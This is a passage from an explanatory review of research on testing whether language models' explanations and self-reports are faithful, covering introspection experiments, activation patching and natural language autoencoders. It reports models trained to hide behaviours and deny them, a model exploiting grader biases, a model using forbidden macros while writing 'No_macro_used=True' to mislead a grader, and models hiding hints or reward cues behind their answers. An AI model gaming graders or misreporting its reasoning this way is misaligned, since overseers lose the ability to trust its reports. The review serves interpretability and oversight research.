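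GPT-4 did much better, correctly stating 72 per cent of the rules from the three types it applied best. But it had learned these rules from labelled examples in its prompt, and anyone who read the prompt could have worked them out. GPT-3's failure is more striking because its prompt also contained labelled examples.

The gap between GPT-3's 0 per cent and GPT-4o's correlation of 0.54 exaggerates the progress. Sherburn and colleagues gave no credit for a nearly correct rule, whereas a report with one wrong sign can still correlate fairly well with the true weights. If GPT-4o had needed to get all five weights right, it might have failed almost every time.

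In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe a much wider range of behaviour in prose. They trained hundreds of copies of a Llama model to behave in known ways, such as playing down fire risks, and then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these copies describe its own behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave in undesirable ways and to deny it when questioned. An AI agent investigating these models identified the hidden behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool.

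This shows that trained-in behaviour can serve as an answer key for prose, but the standard was loose, because the agent made ten guesses about each model and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The adapter also often describes behaviour that a model doesn't have, usually behaviour from the adapter's own training. In a further test on a model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviours but never the aim that connected them.

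### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

These experiments all compare a report with behaviour, so they can't show where an accurate report came from. Training might lead a model to choose noisy vacuum systems for Bourne and, separately, to store the statement "Bourne likes noise". When asked about Bourne, the model would repeat that statement without using anything involved in its choices.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Their main example comes from work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to prefer risky options and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. If such a model had merely stored that description, it would keep describing itself that way even if it stopped preferring risky options.

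A report is grounded if it depends causally on the state or process it describes, so that changing the state or process would change the report. Morris and Plunkett take the term from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists grounding and accuracy as separate requirements. A lucky guess, for example, is accurate but not grounded. Morris and Plunkett argue that grounding matters most in unfamiliar situations, because training can't give a model a stored description of how it will behave in every one of them.

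Hint tests have the same problem. A hint might change a model's answer and separately prompt the model to mention the hint. The explanation would pass, but the model might have mentioned the hint even if the hint hadn't changed its answer.

To rule out a bypass, Morris and Plunkett propose changing a model's internals in a way that couldn't plausibly lead to an accurate report unless the model detected the change. Their best example is an experiment in which Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model's activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Capital letters have nothing to do with injected thoughts, so it seemed that the model could correctly answer "yes" only by detecting the change.

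A reader commenting on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggested another explanation. The added pattern might make the model more likely to bring up the concept, and answering "yes" would give it a chance to do so. Lindsey then changed the prompt so the model would also discuss a concept after answering "no", and he got similar results. The reader accepted this as decent evidence but still thought a subtler bypass was possible.

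Results from other models are less encouraging. Singh and colleagues found that four open-weight models often reported an injection when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. The models may have detected that something was unusual without being able to tell what. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open-weight models did no better than chance at reporting changes to their computation. Simple classifiers given the same activations detected the changes with 75 to 96 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained the information even though the models didn't report it.

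### Does the model know more than an outsider could?

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different requirement. It responds to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which argues for a "lightweight" definition of introspection. Under that definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description.

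Song and colleagues object that this is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and correctly says that he has a fever, his temperature has caused an accurate report, but the experimenter could have learned the same thing from the thermometer. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

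Their experiments concern another kind of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Comşa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models and varied the request. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence. In a similar comparison, the explanation swap in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanations did have a small advantage.

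GPT-4o's reports about its trained preferences pass part of this test, because an outsider who saw only the prompt couldn't guess the random weights. But someone who could question the model at length could estimate the weights from its choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. Singh and colleagues therefore conclude that the model has privileged access only compared with an observer limited to a single conversation. To meet the full requirement, its reports would have to be more reliable than a regression that used no more computation, and the one-letter choices the regression needs take little computation to collect.

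A report can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. A stored statement about Bourne might meet Song and colleagues' requirement by saving an outsider a lot of computation, even though it isn't grounded. A grounded report could fail their requirement if an outsider could find out the same thing with little computation. Meeting their requirement may be enough for someone who just wants to know the bank model's preferences, but grounding matters more for someone who wants to know whether the model's account of itself will stay accurate when its behaviour changes.

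### A check that ignores what the report says

If a report is grounded, the parts of the model that produce its decisions should also help produce the report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this overlap. They repeated the character experiment with the open-weight Qwen3 models, training adapters and leaving the models' original weights unchanged.

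Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its trained preferences accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to reverse their actual preferences, which the researchers can't fully explain. A further training run of the largest model produced two useful checkpoints, or saved versions:

| Correlation | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
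|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and target weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights and learned weights | about 0.25 | 0.83 |

Both checkpoints choose well, but only the later one also reports well, even though the training never included a report. Atkinson and colleagues call the second row faithfulness, but Parcalabescu and Frank would call it self-consistency, because the learned weights come from the model's choices.

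The researchers first looked for where the preferences were stored. When they removed the adapter's layers in order, choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the earlier one. They also trained adapters on only some layers of a smaller, 40-layer Qwen model. Training just the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made reports much more accurate than training all of them, and training only later layers never produced accurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough that the model's existing machinery for putting information into words can use it.

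They then developed a check that doesn't use the content of the reports:

1. Train a small new adapter for one unfamiliar character on top of each checkpoint, using the same data for both.
2. Turn the adapter up gradually from off to on while the model makes decisions, and estimate how much each of its components contributes to the change in the output.
3. Do the same while the model reports its weights.
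4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions.

The second and third steps use attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the results of many separate interventions inside a model. The last step makes the same kind of comparison as CC-SHAP, but uses components of the adapter instead of words in the input. The program never checks whether the reported numbers are right, so the method would work even if the reports were in a code nobody could read.

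The researchers did this for 32 pairs of adapters. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well but one reported very accurately (a correlation above 0.9) and the other poorly (below 0.3). The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the poor ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both decisions and reports. In the poor reporters, layer 38 contributed most to reports, but layer 49 contributed most to decisions.

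### Switching on only the important parts

Attributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also tested the overlap directly. They ranked each adapter's weight matrices, the blocks of numbers that make it up, by importance to one task. They then switched on only the highest-ranked ones and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned:

share recovered = 1 − (difference from the full adapter with the top matrices on ÷ difference with none on)

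The differences are Kullback–Leibler divergences between the models' output probabilities. If the divergence is 0.8 with every matrix off and 0.2 with the top ten on, those ten recover 75 per cent of the effect.

The poor reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the accurate reporters to recover the same share. In the accurate reporters, the matrices that mattered most for choosing a vacuum system also reproduced much of the report about vacuum systems, and vice versa. This result supports the similarity scores with evidence from an intervention. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in the accurate reporters, which fits the idea that their decisions and reports share more of the adapter.

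Sherburn and colleagues had suggested a similar comparison two years earlier to distinguish a model that describes its own reasoning from one that writes a plausible-sounding rule. They couldn't have learned much from it at the time, because GPT-3 hardly ever stated a rule correctly.

### What the similarity score can't settle

The score separates groups better than individual models. The accurate reporters' scores averaged 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen poor one only about 80 per cent of the time. Atkinson and colleagues accept that a low score is weak evidence against a report, but consider a high score sufficient evidence that the report is faithful. That seems too strong, because a model could use the same components for both tasks and still get the numbers wrong.

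The design also has a confound, because every accurate reporter was built on checkpoint 3000 and every poor one on checkpoint 1000. The scores might therefore reflect some other effect of longer training. To look for the pattern within a single model, the researchers compared 100 characters at checkpoint 1000, where reports were more accurate for some characters than for others. The correlation between accuracy and similarity was only 0.197, with a confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.375 that barely excludes zero. The researchers treat this as only an encouraging sign.

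Results from Gemma 4 models gave mixed support for these findings. As before, only the large model reported accurately, and a version that reported well stored its preferences in early layers. But there was no long delay between learning to choose and learning to report. The similarity scores come only from Qwen.

The poor reporters may also be better at reporting their preferences than these results suggest. In most of the experiments, the Qwen models had to answer immediately. In the one run where the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, including the period when its immediate reports were poor. It may have worked out its preferences by considering imaginary choices, much as an outsider would.

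The hardest question is what the shared components show. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained to choose risky or safe options, as in Betley and colleagues' work. They found that the training mostly amounted to adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations. For the safe version, the words most closely linked to this pattern included "cautious" and "lowering". The pattern could change both the model's choices and its description of itself.

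A model like this would probably have a high similarity score, since its choices and its self-description depend on the same added pattern. But the self-description wouldn't depend on the process of choosing, so whether it counts as grounded depends on its content. "I tend to avoid risk" describes a general leaning, which is more or less what the added pattern is. "I compared the possible losses and picked the smaller one" describes a process, and the added pattern is no evidence that the model did this.

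Atkinson and colleagues define grounding by the process that produces the behaviour, but treat a shared immediate cause as evidence of grounding. They also raise the opposite possibility, that some accurate reporters with low scores are "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but are produced by a process unconnected with their decisions. The experiments can't show whether any of the 32 were correct confabulators.

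### Five numbers and a real explanation

These methods work because each attribute has one weight and the contributions add up. Many decisions don't have this form. The bank's three-line rule uses missed payments only if the applicant's debts are low enough, so no single weight describes how much missed payments matter. A regression on the rule's decisions would still produce one, and a model that accurately described the rule could be marked down because its description didn't match that weight.

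The reports also describe general preferences, whereas people usually want to know the reason for one decision. The two can differ, as with the loan formula. Bourne's largest weight is for noise, but the main reason for choosing A was its weaker suction.

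## Comparing explanations with measurements inside the model

A researcher looking for the reason behind one decision can measure the model's activations while it makes that decision. A program can search the activations for a concept, or change an activation and test whether the decision changes. Both methods require access to the activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

### One run of activation patching

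Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with the sentence "Paris is the capital of", which a model completes with "France". With invented probabilities, a patching experiment might go as follows:

1. The model reads "Paris is the capital of" and gives "France" a probability of 95 per cent. The program saves all the activations.
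2. The model reads "Rome is the capital of" and gives "France" 1 per cent.
3. The model reads the Rome sentence again, but at layer 10 the program overwrites the activation for "Rome" with the one it saved for "Paris". The remaining layers run as usual, and "France" gets 61 per cent.

Changing the city lowered the probability of "France" by 94 percentage points, and patching this one activation restored 60 of them, so it must carry much of the information about which city the sentence names. Patching the activation at the word "capital" in an early layer would do almost nothing, because it is nearly the same in both runs. The program repeats the third step for every layer and every word to produce a grid of effects.

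### What drives the answer and what drives the explanation

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) uses patching to make one grid of layers and input words for a model's answer and another for its explanation. The explanation's grid is an average over all the words of the explanation. The paper's score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two grids. CC-SHAP is similar, but it uses Shapley values and covers only input words. Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of deciding and reporting follows the same principle.

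For the second run, the researchers swapped words in the input so that the right answer changed. Earlier work had added random noise to the words instead. When Yeo and colleagues tried noise on ComVE, a task where the model picks the statement that violates common sense, a small Gemma model gave both answers similar probabilities. Swapping words made the other answer the more probable one, so the swap changed the question without making the model's output uncertain.

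They also compared patching with SHAP. Patching gave the swapped words more weight than the rest of the input in nearly 95 per cent of cases, while SHAP did so much less often. But the comparison is biased towards patching, which is almost bound to find large effects in the swapped words because the two inputs differ only there.

The table shows the scores for three sizes of Gemma 2, with the base version first and the chat version second. Each score comes from 100 examples and is averaged over three repetitions.

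| Model | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.11 | −0.06 → 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.51 |

The chat version scored higher in all nine comparisons. With CC-SHAP, it scored higher in only five, so the finding depends partly on the measure. The prompts may also have contributed, because they included three worked examples for the base models and none for the chat models.

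A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret because both grids come from swapping the same words, which builds in some similarity. A useful baseline would be the score for an explanation the model wrote about something else in the same input, but the main results don't include one. The measure also shares CC-SHAP's main weakness. It doesn't check the explanation's content, so a false explanation can score well.

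Yeo and colleagues consider their score closer to true faithfulness than earlier scores, but they accept that proving complete faithfulness would require reverse-engineering billions of parameters.

### Checking the concepts an explanation names

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, do take the content of the explanation into account. Another language model extracts the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons. A program then checks each concept inside the part of the model that carries the decision, which researchers call a circuit. The score is the share of concepts that pass:

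faithfulness = named concepts that pass the internal check ÷ all named concepts

In one example, a model classifies a contract clause, and its explanation names three concepts: obligations after termination, how long the surviving terms last, and payments that remain due. Two of the three affected the classification, so the explanation scores 0.67.

The criterion for passing depends on the task. For two-step questions, the program only checks whether the concept is present. For example, a model can complete "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed Persona is" by first identifying Ingmar Bergman and then his country, Sweden. If the explanation names Bergman, the program checks whether the activations at the last word of the film's title represent him.

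The program uses a method called Patchscopes. It copies an activation into a new prompt, "What is the following?", in place of the item being asked about, and the same model generates a description of the activation. For the Gemma models, the program collects two descriptions from each of seven layers, and the explanation passes if Bergman appears in any of the 14.

For classifying news articles and contract clauses, the program tests whether the concept affects the decision. It averages the activations for texts that contain a concept, such as "sports events", and subtracts the average for texts that don't. The result is a direction that represents the concept. The program then removes this direction from the model's activations in small steps and fits a straight line to the probability of the original answer. If the line falls by a statistically significant amount, the concept passes. (The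 formulas in the paper, read literally, would pass concepts whose removal raises the probability, so presumably one of them lacks a minus sign.)

The table gives the average scores in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for explanations of correct answers and the second for explanations of wrong ones.

| Model | Two-step questions | News articles | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4 / 57.6 | 54.6 / 65.1 | 58.9 / 40.5 |
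| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 / 55.0 | 96.0 / 92.3 | 56.0 / 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8 / 60.2 | 74.0 / 72.4 | 53.0 / 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1 / 32.6 | 86.6 / 84.1 | 94.8 / 84.4 |

Explanations of correct answers usually scored higher, though not for the smallest model on two of the three tasks. Larger Gemma models did better on the two-step questions but not on the others. On a harder set of two-step questions, 73 per cent of the 27B model's explanations of correct answers named the right intermediate step, but only 27 per cent passed.

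The score counts only concepts that the explanation names, so omissions do not lower it. An explanation that names one minor influence and leaves out the main one can score 1.

The test for news and contracts also does not account for the size of an effect. A model gives the same output whenever its activations are the same, so the points have almost no random scatter around the fitted line. If removing a concept steadily lowered the probability of an answer from 90.0 to 89.9 per cent, the fall could be statistically significant, and the concept would then count as much as one whose removal reversed the decision.

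### Present in the activations but not used

A more serious weakness of the test for two-step questions is that a concept can be present in a model without affecting its answer. When a model processes the title *Persona*, its activations may well represent Bergman, since texts about the film so often mention him. But the model might get "Sweden" from a direct association between the film and the country. The program would still find Bergman in the activations and pass the explanation "Bergman directed it, and he was Swedish", even though that representation didn't affect the answer.

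Patching could help tell the two cases apart. A researcher could replace the part of the activation that represents Bergman with the corresponding part for a Japanese director. If the model still answered "Sweden", that would suggest it hadn't used Bergman.

Bhan and colleagues' results suggest that shortcuts of this kind are common. Even when the models answered correctly, the program found the right intermediate step in their activations only 48 to 65 per cent of the time. The researchers think this is because models often reach the answer in another way. Some of the steps may also have been present in places the program didn't check.

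### Training a model to report the measurements

Li and colleagues collected internal measurements from many experiments on a model, then trained a copy of the model to predict the results in words. The copy describes the original model, which the training leaves unchanged.

They asked three kinds of question. The first was about features, which are directions in a model's activations that researchers try to match with a meaning. If a direction is most active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The second was about what a patching experiment would do, such as whether putting an activation from the Rome sentence into the Paris sentence would change the answer to "Italy". The third was about whether removing a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and to what.

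The table shows how often the explainer's whole prediction was correct when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Patching experiments | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Both models improved greatly with training, and Qwen learned to explain Qwen better than Llama did. Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6 per cent of cases, when it mattered in about half. This is consistent with the hint tests, in which models often fail to acknowledge a hint they relied on.

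Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. The untrained scores are consistent with this, but the trained ones suggest that a model can learn to report at least some facts about its own processing.

The source of the model's advantage is less clear. On the feature questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 for describing the same features. But two closely related models, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1. A much larger Llama with 70 billion parameters scored only 63.9, but 74.1 after the researchers trained it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. The advantage on these questions therefore seems to come largely from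 having activations similar to those of the model being described, which a closely related model also has.

That can't explain the gap on the hint questions, where the explainer receives only text. But predicting the effect of removing a hint requires knowing how Qwen would answer without it, and a copy of Qwen has an advantage because it would probably give the same answer. This self-knowledge is useful, but it covers what the model would do and little of how it decides.

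### When the reference standard is wrong

A program that compares an explanation with internal measurements treats the measurements as correct. But a feature label or a decoded concept is also an explanation of the model, and it can be wrong. When it is, the program may mark down a faithful explanation or, worse, pass an unfaithful one because it contains the same error.

Li and colleagues found many errors of the first kind. A person reviewed 100 feature descriptions that had scored zero and attributed 43.5 per cent of them to vague or incorrect reference labels. Only about 27 per cent were clearly due to errors by the explainer. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its reference label was about technical computing terms, while the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts. The explainer's descriptions even predicted the features'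 activity slightly better than the reference labels did, probably because training on many labels had averaged out some of their errors.

The review could find errors only where the explainer's description differed from the label. If both had been wrong in the same way, the explainer would have scored high and nobody would have checked its description.

One of Bhan and colleagues' examples shows how an explanation and a measurement might share an error. A model correctly answered that the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse was William Chomsky, but explained that her husband was Morris Halle. Decoding the model's activations produced the name of Noam Chomsky, her actual husband, so the explanation failed the check. When the researchers adjusted the activations in a direction associated with high faithfulness scores, the model's new explanation named Noam Chomsky and passed.

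The first explanation was certainly false about her husband. But the activations came from the end of the name "Carol Chomsky", and a model asked to describe an activation for "Chomsky" might well mention the most famous person with that surname without having worked out whom Carol married. The new explanation could have come from the same association, and it would then agree with the description even if the answer had come from somewhere else. Such adjustments turned 8 to 11 per cent of the failing explanations of two-step questions into passing ones, but how much a pass means depends on the decoding.

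Bhan and colleagues tested their measure in a way that doesn't rely on decoding. For questions the model had got wrong, they supplied one of the two steps, for example by adding that Bergman directed *Persona*. The added fact should help most when the model had gone wrong at that step, so when an explanation names the wrong person, the fact should help more if the explanation is faithful. They ran two tests of this kind and one that changed the second half of the question, each on three models. On the full set of questions, the results were in the predicted direction in eight of nine cases, though some were close to zero. This support is modest, but the tests are useful evidence because they could have contradicted the measure.

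### What the evidence should rule out

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter standard for claims about what goes on inside a model. Every favourable result needs a control that resembles the real test as closely as possible but contains no information about the concept in question, and only the difference between the two results counts as evidence.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions that began with a false hint, "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations attributed the answer to the hint in at most 6.4 per cent of cases. When an explanation does not mention the hint, the computation that wrote it may still have used the hint, or may not have used it at all.

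Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of use in three ways and gave each its own control:

| Apparent evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the hint's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect, short of the required 2 |
| Copying activations from the decision into the explanation run changes the output | Activations from a run with a different hint | The output moved by 0.194 with the real hint and 0.189 with the other |
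| A direction in the activations shows which option the hint named | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | In Llama 3.2 3B, the scrambled direction produced 61–76% of the real one's effect |

The most instructive result is in the last row, where the option named by the hint could be predicted almost perfectly from Llama 3.2 3B's activations, with an R² of 0.955 (1 is perfect). Removing the direction used for this prediction had a statistically clear effect on the explanation, and a larger one than removing a random direction with similar statistical properties. But removing a direction fitted to meaningless labels produced most of the same effect, so most of it had nothing to do with the option the hint named.

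The effect was also only 0.28 per cent as large as that of changing the hint itself. Such a small effect is unsurprising because the edit changed one position and left the hint in the prompt, where later computations could still use it. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the experiments didn't establish that the explanations used the hint.

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the standard on one test. A check then showed that the real edit had changed the activations about 3 times as much as one control edit and 12 times as much as the other, which could account for the result. Edits along two directions set to the same length can still change the model by different amounts.

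The standard could be applied to *NeuroFaith* fairly easily. For each concept, a program could fit a second direction to shuffled labels, make an edit of the same size along it, and pass the concept only if removing the real direction had a clearly larger effect. For decoded concepts, the program could count how often Patchscopes produces the names of people associated with a film but irrelevant to the question. If those names appeared as often as the director's, finding the director's name would be weak evidence that the model had used it.

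### What interventions can establish

A defender of internal measurements can reply that interventions test causes directly. When replacing an activation changes the answer from "France" to "Italy", nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right or trust a label. Li and colleagues' patching questions have a better answer key than their feature questions because it records what the model did after the change, and anyone with the model can repeat the experiment.

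This is a good reply, but an intervention only establishes that a particular change had a particular effect. A researcher still needs controls to show that the activation represents Paris, or that the model relies on it in ordinary use. Eftekharizadeh cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that a patch can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which a researcher could then mistake for one the model ordinarily uses.

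Finding no effect can also mislead, as it can when a tester edits the input. If the bank's applicant has both high debts and two missed payments, replacing the activations that represent her debts won't change the refusal, even though her debts caused it.

Li and colleagues don't think trained explanations can replace such experiments. They recommend checking them against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

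### Values, comparisons and rules

Even a perfect measurement of concepts would cover only part of an ordinary explanation. Suppose the bank's model writes, "Her repayments are 45 per cent of her income, which is over the 40 per cent limit, so I didn't consider her payment record." *NeuroFaith* could test whether debt affected the refusal, but it would give the same score if the explanation put her repayments at 60 per cent or the limit at 30.

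The 45 per cent figure is in her file, so finding it in the activations would show only that the model had read it. To check the comparison, a researcher would have to find where the model represents the ratio, replace it with other values, and see whether the decision changes at 40 per cent. Even then, the evidence would come from one applicant, which isn't enough to show that the limit applies to all of them. The last part of the sentence, about the payment record, is a claim that something didn't happen. *NeuroFaith* would skip it, because *NeuroFaith* extracts only the concepts that an explanation gives as reasons. If an intervention on the payment record had no effect, that would be consistent with the claim, but the model might still have considered the record without it changing the decision.

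## Rebuilding the model's internal state from the explanation

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduces a fully automatic way to check descriptions of a model's activations, without anyone choosing a concept to search for or relying on labels that may be wrong. One model describes an activation in ordinary sentences, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The paper's rationale is that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, but a program can compare two lists of numbers.

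### How the training works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the system from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads the description and outputs a list of numbers. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Training has four steps:

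1. The original model reads a large amount of text. A program saves its activations from one layer and scales each to a length of 1.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and writes short notes on what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these notes from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the notes.
3. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor turns each one into a copy.
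4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to close copies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier writing style. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the original to its copy ÷ average squared distance from the original to the mean activation)

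A perfect copy scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean activation would score 0. The NLAs reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

This formula doesn't require readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the second step in early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the score went up. The notes and the style penalty keep the descriptions readable, but they also mean the verbaliser learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them.

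### From a state to a decision

An NLA describes one activation, which is the model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. It doesn't explain a decision. If an NLA applied to the bank's model produced "an applicant from a poor district", the model might have represented her district without using it to refuse her. A researcher has to show that changing the state changes the decision, and then compare the model's own explanation with what the experiment found.

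The reconstructor makes the first of these steps fairly easy. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description referred to a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then usually stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". However, the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

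In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, and adding the resulting difference to the activation, produced more odd numbers than adding a random pattern did. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this connects the state to the choice. But they point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

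An NLA can also contradict what a model writes. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, while the model's output mentioned neither. Such descriptions would be a good way to catch unfaithful explanations if they were reliable.

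### Informative descriptions full of invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as identifying a property of the text the model had been reading. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the descriptions carry information, but not that an NLA is needed to get it.

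An auditing experiment gives better evidence of that. The researchers had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motivation to exploit the known biases of an automatic grader. Without access to the model's training data, the agent identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that the small model Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language or age group from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's text. The activations evidently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

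The descriptions also contain many false statements. In the rhyming example, the NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims about the text "substantial" and found that it stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were right more often than details. For example, the NLA described a text about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby words. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

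*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures confabulation by having a language model split each description into single claims and compare them with the source text, leaving out predictions and claims about hidden computation. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. But another language model that saw only the descriptions answered questions about the text with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

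In one example, the text said that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the passage gave someone's real name, but all the names it contained were wrong (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell).

### A false claim can cost almost nothing

The score applies to the whole description, so it doesn't prevent this. Suppose the activation of the bank's model is three numbers, (0.80, 0.60, 0.05), and the average squared distance to the mean activation is 0.50. The verbaliser writes, "A loan application. The applicant has high debts. She has never missed a payment." All three claims are true, and the reconstructor reproduces the activation exactly.

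| Change to the description | Rebuilt activation | Squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.80, 0.60, 0.05) | 0 | 1.00 |
| "She has missed two payments" | (0.80, 0.60, −0.05) | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| "The applicant has low debts" | (0.80, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The false claim about her payments lowers the score by 0.02, because her payment record accounts for very little of this activation. Real NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8, so a drop that small would be hard to notice. But an applicant or an investigator might care about that claim more than any other.

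Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is worse for claims about what a state does. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state, which may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part gives the state a purpose. Replacing that purpose with a false one, such as guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstructed state. The score therefore supports the part that identifies the state, but an investigator usually wants to know about the purpose.

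Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description damaged the copy more than deleting false ones. This is some evidence that true claims raise the score more than false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. Deleting false claims that were related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, so a false claim that is nearly right can help the reconstructor. All of these claims described the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it.

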